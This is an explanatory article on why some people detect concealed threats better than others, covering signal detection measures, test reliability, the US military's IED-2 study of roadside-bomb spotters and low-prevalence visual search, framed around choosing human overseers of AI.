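# Individual differences in detecting concealed threats, and what they imply for choosing human overseers of AI

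## How detection skill is measured

In a detection task, a person searches many harmless things for a harmful one, such as a bomb in a suitcase, a tumour on a scan, a mine in a field or a fault in a computer program. Armies, airports, factories and hospitals depend on people who do this well, and psychologists have long studied why some of them miss much less than others. The research has a newer application in artificial intelligence, where systems now write software, summarise documents and recommend diagnoses, and make some errors that are hard to see. An overseer is a person who checks an AI system's output or conduct and steps in when it is wrong. If people differ in their ability to notice problems, an employer could select overseers for that ability, train them in it, or do both.

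A short guide to search ability from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives some support to both selecting skilled searchers and training people to search. According to the guide, successful search takes perception, memory, attention and decision-making; people vary in all of these, and training can improve all of them. CREST is less sure about transfer, which means applying a skill learned on one task to another. Choosing between selection and training first requires a sound way to measure whether one person detects better than another. Counting finds is not enough, because someone who reports a bomb in every suitcase will find every bomb without any skill at detecting them.

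### Telling targets from harmless items

Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure detection skill. Psychologists first used it to study the perception of faint signals. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes its later use in memory research, medical diagnosis, lie detection and factory inspection. Its use for human oversight of AI is recent. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it for detecting wrong and unfair outputs, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applied it to how AI advice changes the evidence people demand.

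Each item either contains a target or does not, and the person either reports one or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Reporting a real target is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a target in a harmless item is a false alarm, and letting a harmless item through is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that the person reports. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F are enough to describe all four outcomes.

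The theory assumes that each bag arouses some degree of suspicion in the screener. Bags containing a threat arouse more on average, but a badly packed hairdryer can arouse more than a well-hidden knife. The screener reports a threat whenever suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. On a graph, the harmless bags form one bell curve, the dangerous bags form another further to the right, and the criterion is a vertical line that cuts through both. The hit rate is the proportion of the dangerous curve to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the same proportion for the harmless curve. If the screener becomes more willing to report threats, the line moves left and both rates rise. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves overlap less, which means that the screener has become better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

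Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The letter c stands for the position of the criterion. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The z of a proportion is the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell targets from harmless items. A c of 0 puts the criterion where the two curves cross. The person is cautious about reporting a target when c is positive and reports readily when it is negative. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, so the same number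 can mean opposite things in two papers.

Suppose two airport screeners, A and B, each see 1,000 bags, 10 of which hold a threat. A has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. B has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats found, of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Harmless bags reported, of 990 | 198 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 4% | about 11% |
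| Sensitivity (d') | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.70 |

For A, d' is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. For B, it is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.90. B is therefore more sensitive, but misses four threats for every two that A misses because B requires more evidence before stopping a bag. If each screener saw one dangerous bag and one harmless bag side by side and had to pick the dangerous one, these d' values imply, under the theory's assumptions, that A would be right about 88% of the time and B about 91%.

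Whether an airport should prefer A or B is a separate question. A finds two more threats than B but requires about 148 more bag searches, or 74 for each extra threat. That many searches is reasonable to find a bomb but excessive to find a penknife. Plain accuracy doesn't help the airport decide. A judges about 80% of bags correctly and B about 95%, but a screener who waved every bag through would judge about 99% correctly.

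That absurd figure comes from prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, which is 1% here. Prevalence also explains why A raises 198 false alarms and only 8 real ones. There are 99 harmless bags for every dangerous one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If half the bags held a threat and both screeners kept the same rates, 80% of A's alarms would be real and 92% of B's. A test in which half the items contain a target can therefore overstate how often alarms will be correct on the job. The screeners' rates may also change with prevalence, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

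The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters when choosing between hiring and training, because an instruction can often change a person's criterion. In 1949 the radiologist L. H. Garland pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This disturbed the profession until researchers showed that differing criteria were part of the reason. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the remedy was to have radiologists read all the images with a low criterion first, then reread the positive ones with a high criterion. An employer who saw only that A finds more threats than B might hire people like A, when telling B to stop more bags would have worked as well or better.

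Whether it would have done better depends on d''s assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide, which looks doubtful for baggage X-rays. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, gave 31 professional screeners 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. In some blocks the screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint. In others they were to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners barely changed their behaviour and were excluded from the analysis. Among the other 21, the hit rate for items that had not appeared in their training rose from 58% to 71%, and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Eye tracking suggested that the screeners looked at the targets about as often as before and that only their readiness to say "yes" had changed. If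 the curves were equally wide, such a change would have left d' the same, but it fell from 1.63 to 1.27.

A possible explanation is that some threats are obvious and others very hard to recognise, which makes the curve for dangerous bags the wider one. An alternative measure, d_a, allows for this:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the dangerous one, and when s is 1 the formula gives d' again. In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues tested 124 screeners, who on average found 70% of the threats with a false-alarm rate of 7%, and estimated s at about 0.5. They recommend calculating d_a with that value in addition to d'. For the two screeners above, d_a reverses the ranking, with A scoring about 1.60 and B about 1.36. If B became more willing to flag bags and flagged 20% of the harmless ones, the equal-width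 model predicts that B would find 85% of the threats, more than A. With s at 0.5, B would find 74%, still fewer than A.

A single hit rate and false-alarm rate for each person are not always enough to tell who is more sensitive. If one person has a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than another, that person is more sensitive, and no model is needed to show it. If one person has higher rates of both, the researcher needs more data, either from testing people under several criteria or from asking how confident they are in each answer and treating each level of confidence as a separate criterion. These confidence ratings are useful for the analysis but are poor evidence of how well someone searches, and CREST advises managers not to rely on how sure searchers feel when judging the accuracy of searches.

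### What a selection test has to show

An employer can hire for detection skill only if people differ in it, the differences last, and a test can measure them before hiring. These conditions are easy to confuse, because one person outscoring another on a single afternoon can seem to support all three.

Differences in score are not yet differences in skill. If A's true hit rate is 80% and B's is 60%, B will still find at least as many threats as A in about 22% of sessions with ten threats each, by luck alone. The reliability of a test is how consistently it ranks the same people, usually expressed as a correlation between two sets of scores: 1 means that the order of people is the same both times, and 0 means that one set gives no information about the other. Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, gave a battery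 of 14 tasks to more than 250 people and found that reliability grows with the number of trials, L, along a simple curve:

R = L / (L + C)

The constant C is large when people are much alike and small when they are spread out. For tasks with right-or-wrong answers, it can be calculated from the average score and the true spread between people. If screeners' true hit rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, C is 20. A test with ten threats then has a reliability of 0.33, and it takes 80 threats to reach 0.80, a common benchmark for good reliability. If real screeners are more alike than that, the test has to be even longer. In the second experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, the hit rates of the 122 screeners analysed had a standard deviation of 7 points over 64 threats. If all the threats were equally hard, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly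 6 points among people of identical skill. On that assumption, the reliability of the hit rate is only about 0.34. The true figure is probably higher, because some threats are harder than others for everybody, which reduces the variation due to chance.

An unreliable test also makes real relationships look weaker than they are. The observed correlation between two measures equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true correlation between detection skill and another ability is 0.50, a ten-threat test with a reliability of 0.33 will produce an observed correlation of at most 0.29, even with a perfect measure of the other ability. A weak correlation from a short test may therefore reflect either a weak relationship or a noisy test.

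A measure of skill should also be stable over time, because a person can perform consistently within one session and differently two weeks later. In *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, Clark, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2022) tested 160 students on four visual tasks and retested 142 of them one to three weeks later. Visual working memory, the number of coloured squares a person can hold in mind, had a reliability of 0.77 between sessions. Keeping track of several moving circles at once had a reliability of only 0.36 or 0.41, depending on the score used, although earlier studies of similar tracking tasks had found consistency of 0.80 and 0.92 within a session. Judged only by consistency within a session, tracking would have looked like a good test of a lasting trait. Kadlec and colleagues conclude that measuring such a trait may take several sessions.

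Many of these tasks are bad at ranking people, partly because psychologists built them for another purpose. Experimenters who want to show how human vision works in general prefer tasks on which everyone performs similarly, which makes it hard to tell individuals apart. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this problem in *The reliability paradox*. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. Almost everyone is slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink, but the size of a person's delay can change considerably from one test to the next. A task's wide use in laboratories is therefore no evidence that it can identify good searchers. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes modified versions of such tests that ranked individuals reliably in under 100 trials.

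Even a reliable and stable score may be unrelated to performance on the job. Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score and later performance at work. Performance in detection jobs is hard to measure, because an airport seldom learns of the threats that its screeners missed. Researchers therefore use planted faults, which are errors or threats deliberately added to the material to see who finds them. Sterchi and colleagues, for instance, merged images of weapons and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags.

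The cleanest way to establish predictive validity is to test applicants, hire some of them, and later compare their scores with their performance. But the hiring distorts the result. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with performance among all applicants. If the employer hires only the top half of scorers, the remaining scores lie closer together, and the correlation among those hired drops to about 0.33. If the employer hires only the top tenth, it drops to about 0.23. The test is still equally valid for the full group of applicants, but the low scorers were not hired, so their performance can't be included in the comparison. Statisticians call this range restriction and have formulas that adjust the correlation back upwards.

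For decades, reviewers of validity studies corrected too much for range restriction, the narrowing of test scores that occurs when a study includes only people who have already been selected. About 80% of validity studies test people already in the job, whom the employer hired on other grounds. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the restriction in such groups is usually small, yet reviewers applied the large corrections that suit studies of applicants. The revised estimates lowered the correlation with overall job performance from 0.54 to 0.33 for work-sample tests, which consist of the job's own tasks, and from 0.51 to 0.31 for tests of general mental ability, with a later estimate of 0.23. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a ninth of the variation in performance. In their original analysis, *Revisiting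 meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) still judged selection procedures useful. These averages cover jobs of every kind, and performance at detection may be easier or harder to predict.

Testing existing staff has another weakness when the aim is to choose newcomers. Experienced screeners may do well on an X-ray test because they have spent years reading X-rays. If so, the test measures what they learned on the job, and a high correlation with performance is weak evidence of who would have learned it fastest. The tests with the best record tend to be those closest to the job, but Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and job knowledge tests do not suit entry-level hiring where people learn the skill after they start. A software company hiring experienced programmers to review AI-written code can give applicants code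 with planted faults and count how many they find, but an airport hiring people who have never seen an X-ray of a suitcase has to test something simpler than the job itself.

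## The US military's search for soldiers who spot roadside bombs

From 2007 to 2009 the US military tried to find out which of its troops were best at spotting roadside bombs, and why. Homemade bombs, which the military calls improvised explosive devices or IEDs, were then the leading cause of death for Marines in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), the Pentagon body responsible for countering them, kept hearing of soldiers who were exceptionally good at finding them. It put $5.4 million into a study called IED-2, short for "identifying experts in detection" of IEDs. Jennifer Murphy, a psychologist at the Army Research Institute, led the study.

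People who noticed something amiss, rather than electronic detectors, accounted for an estimated 90% of the bombs that troops spotted in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some troops have sixth sense for bombs*. But the Army could not tell in advance who those people would be. Murphy complained that commanders had to wait for a tour to unfold to see who was good, according to Leipold (2009) in *Study aims to identify IED detection experts*. Waiting was dangerous because most IED casualties came at the beginning of a tour, when soldiers were still getting to know their surroundings, and at the end, when they were thinking of home.

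### The tests

Murphy's team had no earlier research to show which abilities to measure, so they gave about 300 of the troops every test the researchers thought might be relevant. The team then cut the list to 14 tests, which took each remaining participant about eight hours, according to AFCEA's *Scientists Search for Soldiers' Sixth Sense*, an article from an association for military communications and electronics. The tests covered general intelligence, memory, vigilance, personality and the ability to pick objects out of a background. Four or five of them measured eyesight, including depth perception and sensitivity to contrast. Participants also answered questions about their age, military job, hobbies and upbringing.

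AFCEA reports 700 participants, while Leipold and the Los Angeles Times report about 800. Leipold puts the number of tests at 15 or 16. The participants came from the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps, and ranged from recruits just out of boot camp to people who had deployed two or three times.

To see what the tests could predict, the team also needed scores for bomb detection itself. It used five measures:

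- On an outdoor lane, each participant walked through the woods with the researchers and looked for imitation bombs, some of them designed to be nearly impossible to see.
- In a set of photographs, participants picked out the devices.
- A film followed a person walking through a mock Iraqi town at an Army training centre, and participants looked for the hidden explosives.
- In *DARWARS Ambush!*, a video game built for convoy training, participants sat in a gunner's seat and picked out suspected bombs.
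- On a structured questionnaire, troops rated one another.

The lane most closely resembled the job, although Murphy admitted that researchers "can't put the fear of death into you." Participants also knew that they were looking for bombs, whereas a patrol may walk the same street for weeks and find nothing. Peers may have watched someone work for months, but their ratings also reflect his reputation. If soldiers already believe that country boys are good at finding bombs, they may rate a hunter highly whether or not he finds more.

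No public account reports how closely the five measures agreed, and they may not have agreed closely. *In Battle, Hunches Prove to Be Valuable* (Carey, 2009) reported that, in a preliminary analysis, skill at picking odd shapes out of complex backgrounds predicted performance on some of the bomb simulations, which implies that it did not predict performance on others. False-alarm rates are also missing, so a high score on the lane may reflect a readiness to report bombs as much as an ability to see them.

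### What Murphy reported

Murphy told AFCEA that the best performers tended to be intelligent, attentive and conscientious, with good memories and sound decision-making. People who enjoyed puzzles did well, and many skilled bomb-finders had hunted. Experience played a large role, and most of the strong performers combined it with innate ability. Carey adds that many of them had superb depth perception and could concentrate intensely for long periods, and that good spotters tended to think of themselves as predators rather than prey.

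Murphy considered some of these qualities, such as memory and eyesight, largely fixed, but thought training could improve others, including vigilance and attention to detail.

Murphy advised commanders to look for conscientious people, yet said that personality played only a minimal role. Psychologists usually count conscientiousness as one of the five main dimensions of personality. It may have been the one trait that helped, and only a little, or Murphy may have been using the word in its everyday sense, for someone who does a job carefully. Nobody outside the project can tell which reading is right without the IED-2 figures, but other research makes a small effect plausible. *Detecting Threats from Constituent Parts* (Van De Car, 2015) reviewed studies of people keeping long watches and found mostly weak links between personality and performance, although in one experiment from 2002 conscientious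 people raised fewer false alarms and were more sensitive.

Much of the skill Murphy described was noticing change. Some soldiers who cleared the same road every day would notice a rock that had not been there the day before, or a tyre track that did not belong to their own vehicles. Good route-clearance teams also removed rubbish and plants from the roadside, which left fewer hiding places and made new objects stand out. Donovan Campbell, who led a Marine platoon in the Iraqi city of Ramadi in 2004, told Carey about a Marine who found a bomb cast in concrete because the block looked too symmetrical to be rubble. Campbell thought only someone who knew the rubble in that part of Iraq could have spotted it. Such knowledge is less useful in another city, and a soldier has little chance to show it on a single walk down an unfamiliar lane.

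A few participants who had never deployed immediately picked out devices on the lane that the researchers struggled to see, even though the researchers had the answer key and had walked the course before. Murphy called this baffling. These participants fit the newspapers' talk of a "sixth sense" better than anyone else in the study, but there were too few of them to show what a recruiter should look for. Murphy said that they were too rare to matter statistically and that she had seen only one case herself.

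### Hunters, city streets and video games

The most widely repeated findings concern upbringing. The Los Angeles Times reported that two groups were particularly good at spotting anomalies: people who had hunted in their youth, and people from tough urban neighbourhoods, where it can be important to know which gang controls which block. It also reported that young men from the suburbs who liked video games seemed to lack the other groups' depth perception and peripheral vision, even with 20/20 eyesight.

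These claims come from more than one person. Murphy told AFCEA that commanders should ask whether a soldier had hunted. Steve Burnett, a research psychologist who oversaw the project for JIEDDO, told the Los Angeles Times that hunters and people from urban backgrounds both seemed very adaptable to conditions in Iraq and Afghanistan. The explanation about gamers came from Sergeant Major Todd Burnett, JIEDDO's most senior enlisted man and no relation to the psychologist. He had ridden in more than 1,000 convoys, and roadside bombs had hit his vehicle 19 times. He thought gamers concentrated on the windscreen as if it were a computer screen and did not watch to the left and right. He had once expected them to be good at the job. He had also expected the best spotters to be hunters and a little older than average, and thought birdwatchers would do well. Murphy's remarks to AFCEA, Leipold and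 Carey do not mention gamers.

The sergeant major's explanation also differs from the newspaper's summary. Poor depth perception is a limit of eyesight that an employer could test for, while staring straight ahead is a habit that an instructor might be able to break. If gamers did do worse, the Army would need to know which one caused it before deciding whether to screen them out or teach them to look around.

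Even if many good spotters share a background, that is weak evidence that the background helped them. Chief Warrant Officer Seth Leonard, of the bomb disposal school at Twentynine Palms in California, was not surprised that good spotters came from rural and urban backgrounds, because so many Marines do. If 70% of all Marines come from such places, about 70% of the best spotters will too, even if upbringing makes no difference. Upbringing is a useful clue only if the share is higher among the best spotters than among the rest, and the military has released no such comparison.

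Even a real difference could have another cause. Hunters may be older than gamers, or may have deployed more often or chosen jobs that involve more patrols. Motivation could also matter. Staff Sergeant Stephen Gouak, an instructor at the same school, wanted to add a third group to the newspaper's two, anyone who had lost a friend to an IED, because such people "never stop watching." Murphy's team asked about age, job and background, so it could have compared hunters with non-hunters of the same age and experience, but whether it did is not public. Hunting could be a useful clue even if it only stood in for another factor, but then the Army would do better to measure that factor directly. Soldiers who know that a history of hunting may put them in the front vehicle also have a reason to hide it.

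### The missing numbers

The military classified many of the findings so that bombers would not learn from them, and sent the results to researchers with security clearances for review. The public accounts contain no correlations or average scores, so they cannot show whether hunters found twice as many bombs as other people or 2% more.

Something can "predict" detection even if the relationship is very weak. If AFCEA's figure of 700 is right, about 400 people took the final set of tests. In a group of that size, a correlation of 0.10 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although it accounts for only 1% of the variation in performance. Trying many predictors can also produce significant results by chance. Comparing 14 tests with five measures of detection gives 70 correlations, and three or four of them would be expected to reach significance even if none of the tests had any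 value. Murphy's team may well have allowed for this, but readers without a clearance cannot check.

Records from the war could not show which soldiers were better at spotting bombs either. Murphy told AFCEA that incident reports rarely identified who had seen the bomb first. Those that did left out how many bombs that person had had the chance to find, and how many had gone unnoticed without exploding. Suppose one soldier rides in the lead vehicle, passes 20 bombs and spots 8, while another passes 4 and spots 3. The first soldier finds more bombs, but the second has the higher hit rate, 75% against 40%. Calculating those rates requires knowing how many bombs each soldier missed. The first soldier's bombs may also have been harder to find.

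Murphy's team therefore used imitation bombs, much as researchers add threats to baggage X-rays. IED-2 thus linked test scores only to performance in simulations, and the public record contains no evidence that either the scores or the simulated performance predicted who would find real bombs on a later tour. Sergeant Major Burnett thought that many of the assessments were ready for commanders to use and that some could go into the military's aptitude test. Murphy was more cautious and thought that any selection test would first need extensive checks of its reliability and validity.

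### Published studies of the same question

Older Army research includes detection rates for individual soldiers, which the records from Iraq and Afghanistan could not provide. *Field Dependence and Visual Detection Ability* (Bucklin, 1971) analysed how well 41 soldiers found small camouflaged devices in the jungle of the Panama Canal Zone. The devices included a two-inch metal sphere with tripwires and a flat cloth bag. The soldiers worked in groups of three on 750-metre trails, took turns searching for ten minutes each, and covered their trail once a day for seven days. An observer recorded who found what, and Bucklin scored each soldier by the percentage of devices found.

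In *Predicting Target Detection Performance Using the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery Subtests*, Crumley, Pierce and colleagues (1992) tested soldiers for a job watching video from an unmanned aircraft. Over two hours the soldiers saw 1,440 aerial photographs, each for four and a half seconds, and pressed a switch when they saw a vehicle, a building or another man-made target. Only 90 photographs contained a target. On average the soldiers found about a third of the targets.

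Both studies used the Hidden Figures Test, in which people identify which of five simple shapes is hidden in a complicated drawing. Crumley and colleagues also used Snowy Pictures, in which people identify objects partly obscured by visual clutter.

| Correlation with targets found | Bucklin: 41 soldiers on jungle trails | Crumley and colleagues: about 200 soldiers at a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Figures | 0.36 | 0.20 |
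| Hidden Patterns, an easier test against the clock | not significant | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Snowy Pictures | not used | 0.26 |
| General aptitude for the military | 0.26 | 0.09 (not significant) |

Hidden Figures was a significant predictor in both studies, one on foot in the jungle and the other in front of a television. It also measures an ability similar to the one Carey reported from IED-2, picking odd shapes out of complex backgrounds. It is therefore the best-supported predictor in the public record, though the evidence is limited. Bucklin's study had only 41 soldiers, so the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.06 to 0.60. In the later study, the result was no longer significant when the researchers averaged it with the result from Hidden Patterns, a test meant to measure the same ability. Bucklin suspected that the other tests rewarded speed, which mattered little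 on the trails.

A weak correlation can still be useful to an employer. Crumley and colleagues calculated that a group averaging one standard deviation above the mean on Snowy Pictures would find 2.9 more of the 90 targets, an improvement of about 10%. If scores follow a bell curve, an employer could get such a group by selecting roughly the top 38% of candidates. However, the tests' manual says they are for research, not for selecting people.

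Crumley and colleagues also asked the soldiers whether they hunted. A 1974 experiment by Whittenburg and Collins had found that hunters and people raised in rural areas were better at detecting targets, camouflaged or not. The newer study did not confirm this. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those between its hunters and non-hunters about 36% of the time, and the kind of place where a soldier had grown up made no significant difference either. Soldiers who fished did find significantly more targets, about 31 compared with 24 for those who did not. But the researchers examined eight background questions, and the fishing result would not be significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that they applied to the aptitude scores.

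The hunting claim therefore has one published result in its favour and one that failed to support it, both from long before IED-2. The failure is not decisive, because spotting a lorry on a black-and-white screen differs from noticing disturbed earth beside a road. No published study appears to have retested the claim on roadside bombs since.

Later work did look at how people judge bombs once they have seen them. Van De Car showed participants pictures of IEDs in various states of assembly and asked them to rate the threat on a four-step scale. Ordinary signal detection theory does not suit this task well, since explosives and wires without a detonator are neither harmless nor a working bomb. Van De Car therefore used a "fuzzy" version, in which each item has a true threat level s between 0 and 1, the person's rating becomes a number r on the same scale, and a single answer can be partly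 right:

hit = min(s, r)

miss = max(s − r, 0)

false alarm = max(r − s, 0)

correct rejection = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

If the true threat level is 0.8 and the person rates it 0.5, the answer counts as 0.5 of a hit, 0.3 of a miss and 0.2 of a correct rejection. In the first of two experiments, spatial and mechanical ability predicted performance better when the threat was ambiguous than when it was clearly present or absent. People who can mentally fit the parts together may therefore be better at deciding whether a suspicious object is a bomb. However, the pictures presented the object directly, so the result does not show that these people would have noticed it on a road.

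The Army Research Institute's later reports concentrate on training. Vowels (2010), in *Asymmetric Attention*, proposed teaching soldiers attentiveness, recognition and action as successive skills. Zimmerman, Mueller and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Requisite Components of Visual Threat Detection to Improve Operational Performance*, interviewed soldiers back from deployment, rode along with police officers in Baltimore and ran exercises on computers. They describe threat detection as a cycle of watching for cues, deciding which threats matter most and working out why a cue is there, and they recommend building training around these steps. The Army Research Laboratory had watched soldiers miss visible signs of a buried bomb even while they spent a long time going over the spot with a detector, according to the U.S. Army's *ARL-led studies underway to improve IED visual detection*.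 The laboratory turned to trackers to learn how they read the ground.

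## Who finds rare targets in laboratory search

The soldiers in Crumley and colleagues' study may have missed so many targets partly because only 6% of the photographs contained one. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. It is much stronger in some people than in others, so psychologists have tried both to reduce it in everyone and to predict who resists it.

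### Why people miss rare targets

In a 2005 study by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that rarity changes two decisions people make during a search. A person searching a bag looks at one object after another, deciding whether each is a target and, if it is not, whether to keep looking. When targets are rare, the quitting threshold falls, so people stop sooner and may never look at the target. Their criterion for calling an object a target also becomes stricter, so they may look straight at a gun and dismiss it. Researchers call a miss a selection error if the searcher never looked at the target, and an identification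 error if the searcher looked at it but did not recognise it. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) explain that eye tracking can tell these errors apart.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare than when about half the displays contained one. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because the larger studies found smaller shifts. The shift was greater in experiments that told people after every display whether they had answered correctly, which probably teaches them how rare the targets are. Screeners and radiologists seldom get such prompt feedback, so these experiments may exaggerate the effect in their jobs. Professional searchers showed no reliable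 advantage over novices.

A criterion calculated from hits and false alarms cannot show whether people became less willing to call an item a target or stopped searching sooner, because both reduce the number of targets they report. Eye tracking provides better evidence. Peltier (2017) draws on eye-tracking work in the doctoral dissertation *An Individual Differences Approach to Improving Low Target Prevalence Visual Search Performance* and identifies quitting too soon as the main cause of the misses.

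Mind wandering is another possible explanation for missed rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Mind wandering also made people slower to say that no target was there, whereas early quitting should make them faster. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because their statistical models differed only by small margins.

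### Attempts to reduce the effect

If people give up too early, slowing them down should help. Wolfe's team tried this in 2007 by giving "speeding tickets" to people who answered too fast and making them look at the display again. People slowed down but found no more targets, and Peltier suspects that they may simply have waited after they had stopped searching. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and Peltier describe several other attempts:

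- Researchers showed half of the objects first and the rest a second later, which did not reduce the effect.
- Two teams used eye trackers to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People did not search more thoroughly.
- Fleck and Mitroff let people correct accidental key presses, and the effect disappeared. Other researchers could not reproduce this result.
- Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but rare targets remained at the same disadvantage.
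- Having two people search each display reduced the effect in one study but not in another, and it doubles the labour.

One of the remedies that Wolfe's team tried did raise the hit rate. In the middle of a long session with few targets and no feedback, they inserted a short run of displays in which half contained a target and people learned whether they had answered correctly. The higher hit rate after this run came with more false alarms.

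False feedback has a similar effect. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. They periodically told one group that it was missing about 40% of the cancers, twice the supposed average, regardless of its real score. That group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was no better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without. A plain instruction might also have changed how readily the group reported cancer, without deceiving anyone.

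Becker and colleagues recently got a better result from Wolfe's remedy. They repeated it with 52 students and gave another 50 students a version that scattered 50 extra targets, each followed by feedback, throughout the session. Both groups found more of the rare targets with the remedy than without it. False alarms stayed below 2.2% and did not rise reliably. However, when people had to search for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared as an extra target. Extra pictures of guns might therefore do little to help a screener find a bomb.

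### Tests that predict who finds rare targets

Schwark and colleagues instead asked which people find rare targets without help. Of their 40 participants, three found none and eight found all of them. People with greater working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, had higher hit rates. They also took longer to decide that no target was present, and Schwark and colleagues concluded that these people had higher quitting thresholds. Hit rates of 0% and 100% are more likely when a test contains few targets, so luck may account for some of the spread.

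Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested the idea on more people and with more tests. They analysed the results of 141 students, who had to report whether a display of 24 letters contained a T. The other letters were Ls, drawn with the strokes slightly offset so that they resembled Ts. In one part of the experiment, 27 of 270 displays contained a T, a prevalence of 10%, and in another, 27 of 54 did, a prevalence of 50%.

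| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 58% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Average time before correctly answering "absent" | 6.5 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Sensitivity (d'), calculated from the average rates | 2.26 | 2.40 |
| Criterion (c), calculated from the average rates | 0.93 | 1.45 |

The criterion rose and sensitivity hardly changed, as in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined. Early quitting could explain most of the extra misses. If the chance of finding a T were proportional to search time, the drop from 6.5 to 4.9 seconds would alone have cut the hit rate from 58% to 43%.

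The students differed widely. At 10% prevalence their hit rates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, three times that of the professional screeners in the second experiment by Sterchi and colleagues. To see what could predict these differences, Peltier and Becker gave the students four more tests, which with the search tasks took about an hour:

- For working memory, students looked briefly at four to eight coloured squares and then had to say whether one of them had changed colour.
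- For vigilance, they watched 410 letters appear one by one for 15 minutes and pressed a button whenever an X followed an A.
- For attentional control, they reported on which side of the screen a square appeared, after an arrow that sometimes pointed the wrong way.
- For personality, they answered 20 questions.

Peltier and Becker measured accuracy as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A model with five predictors accounted for about 52% of the variation in accuracy at 10% prevalence. The table shows how much each predictor could account for alone.

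| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy at 10% prevalence | Share of variation, taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the same search at 50% prevalence | 0.67 | 45% |
| Visual working memory | 0.29 | 8% |
| Vigilance | 0.29 | 8% |
| Attentional control | 0.28 | 8% |
| Introversion | 0.12 (not significant) | 1% |

The same search at 50% prevalence alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in students' performance when Ts were rare, and the other four measures together add only about seven percentage points. Students did the same task in both searches, with more Ts to find at 50%, so the 50% search doesn't test a separate ability. In a later study, Peltier found reliabilities of 0.78 for a search at 10% prevalence and 0.86 at 50%. If those figures also held here, the correlation between the two searches would be about 0.82 without measurement error. People who are good at finding common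 targets are therefore mostly the same people who are good at finding rare ones.

That is useful because testing people on rare targets takes a long time. In breast screening, about 0.3% of scans contain a cancer, so a test with realistic prevalence would need 9,000 scans to include 27 cancers, compared with 54 scans at 50% prevalence. However, the lowest prevalence in the experiment was 10%, and the ranking of searchers might change when targets are much rarer.

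Peltier and Becker also argue that their predictors identify people suited to rare-target search in particular. The evidence is weak, because working memory and vigilance also correlated with accuracy at 50% prevalence, at 0.18 and 0.21. They have better evidence that the best students were not simply more willing to report a T. Students who did well at 50% prevalence raised fewer false alarms at 10%, with a correlation of −0.32. But this evidence is limited, because the average student raised only about one false alarm in 243 displays without a T.

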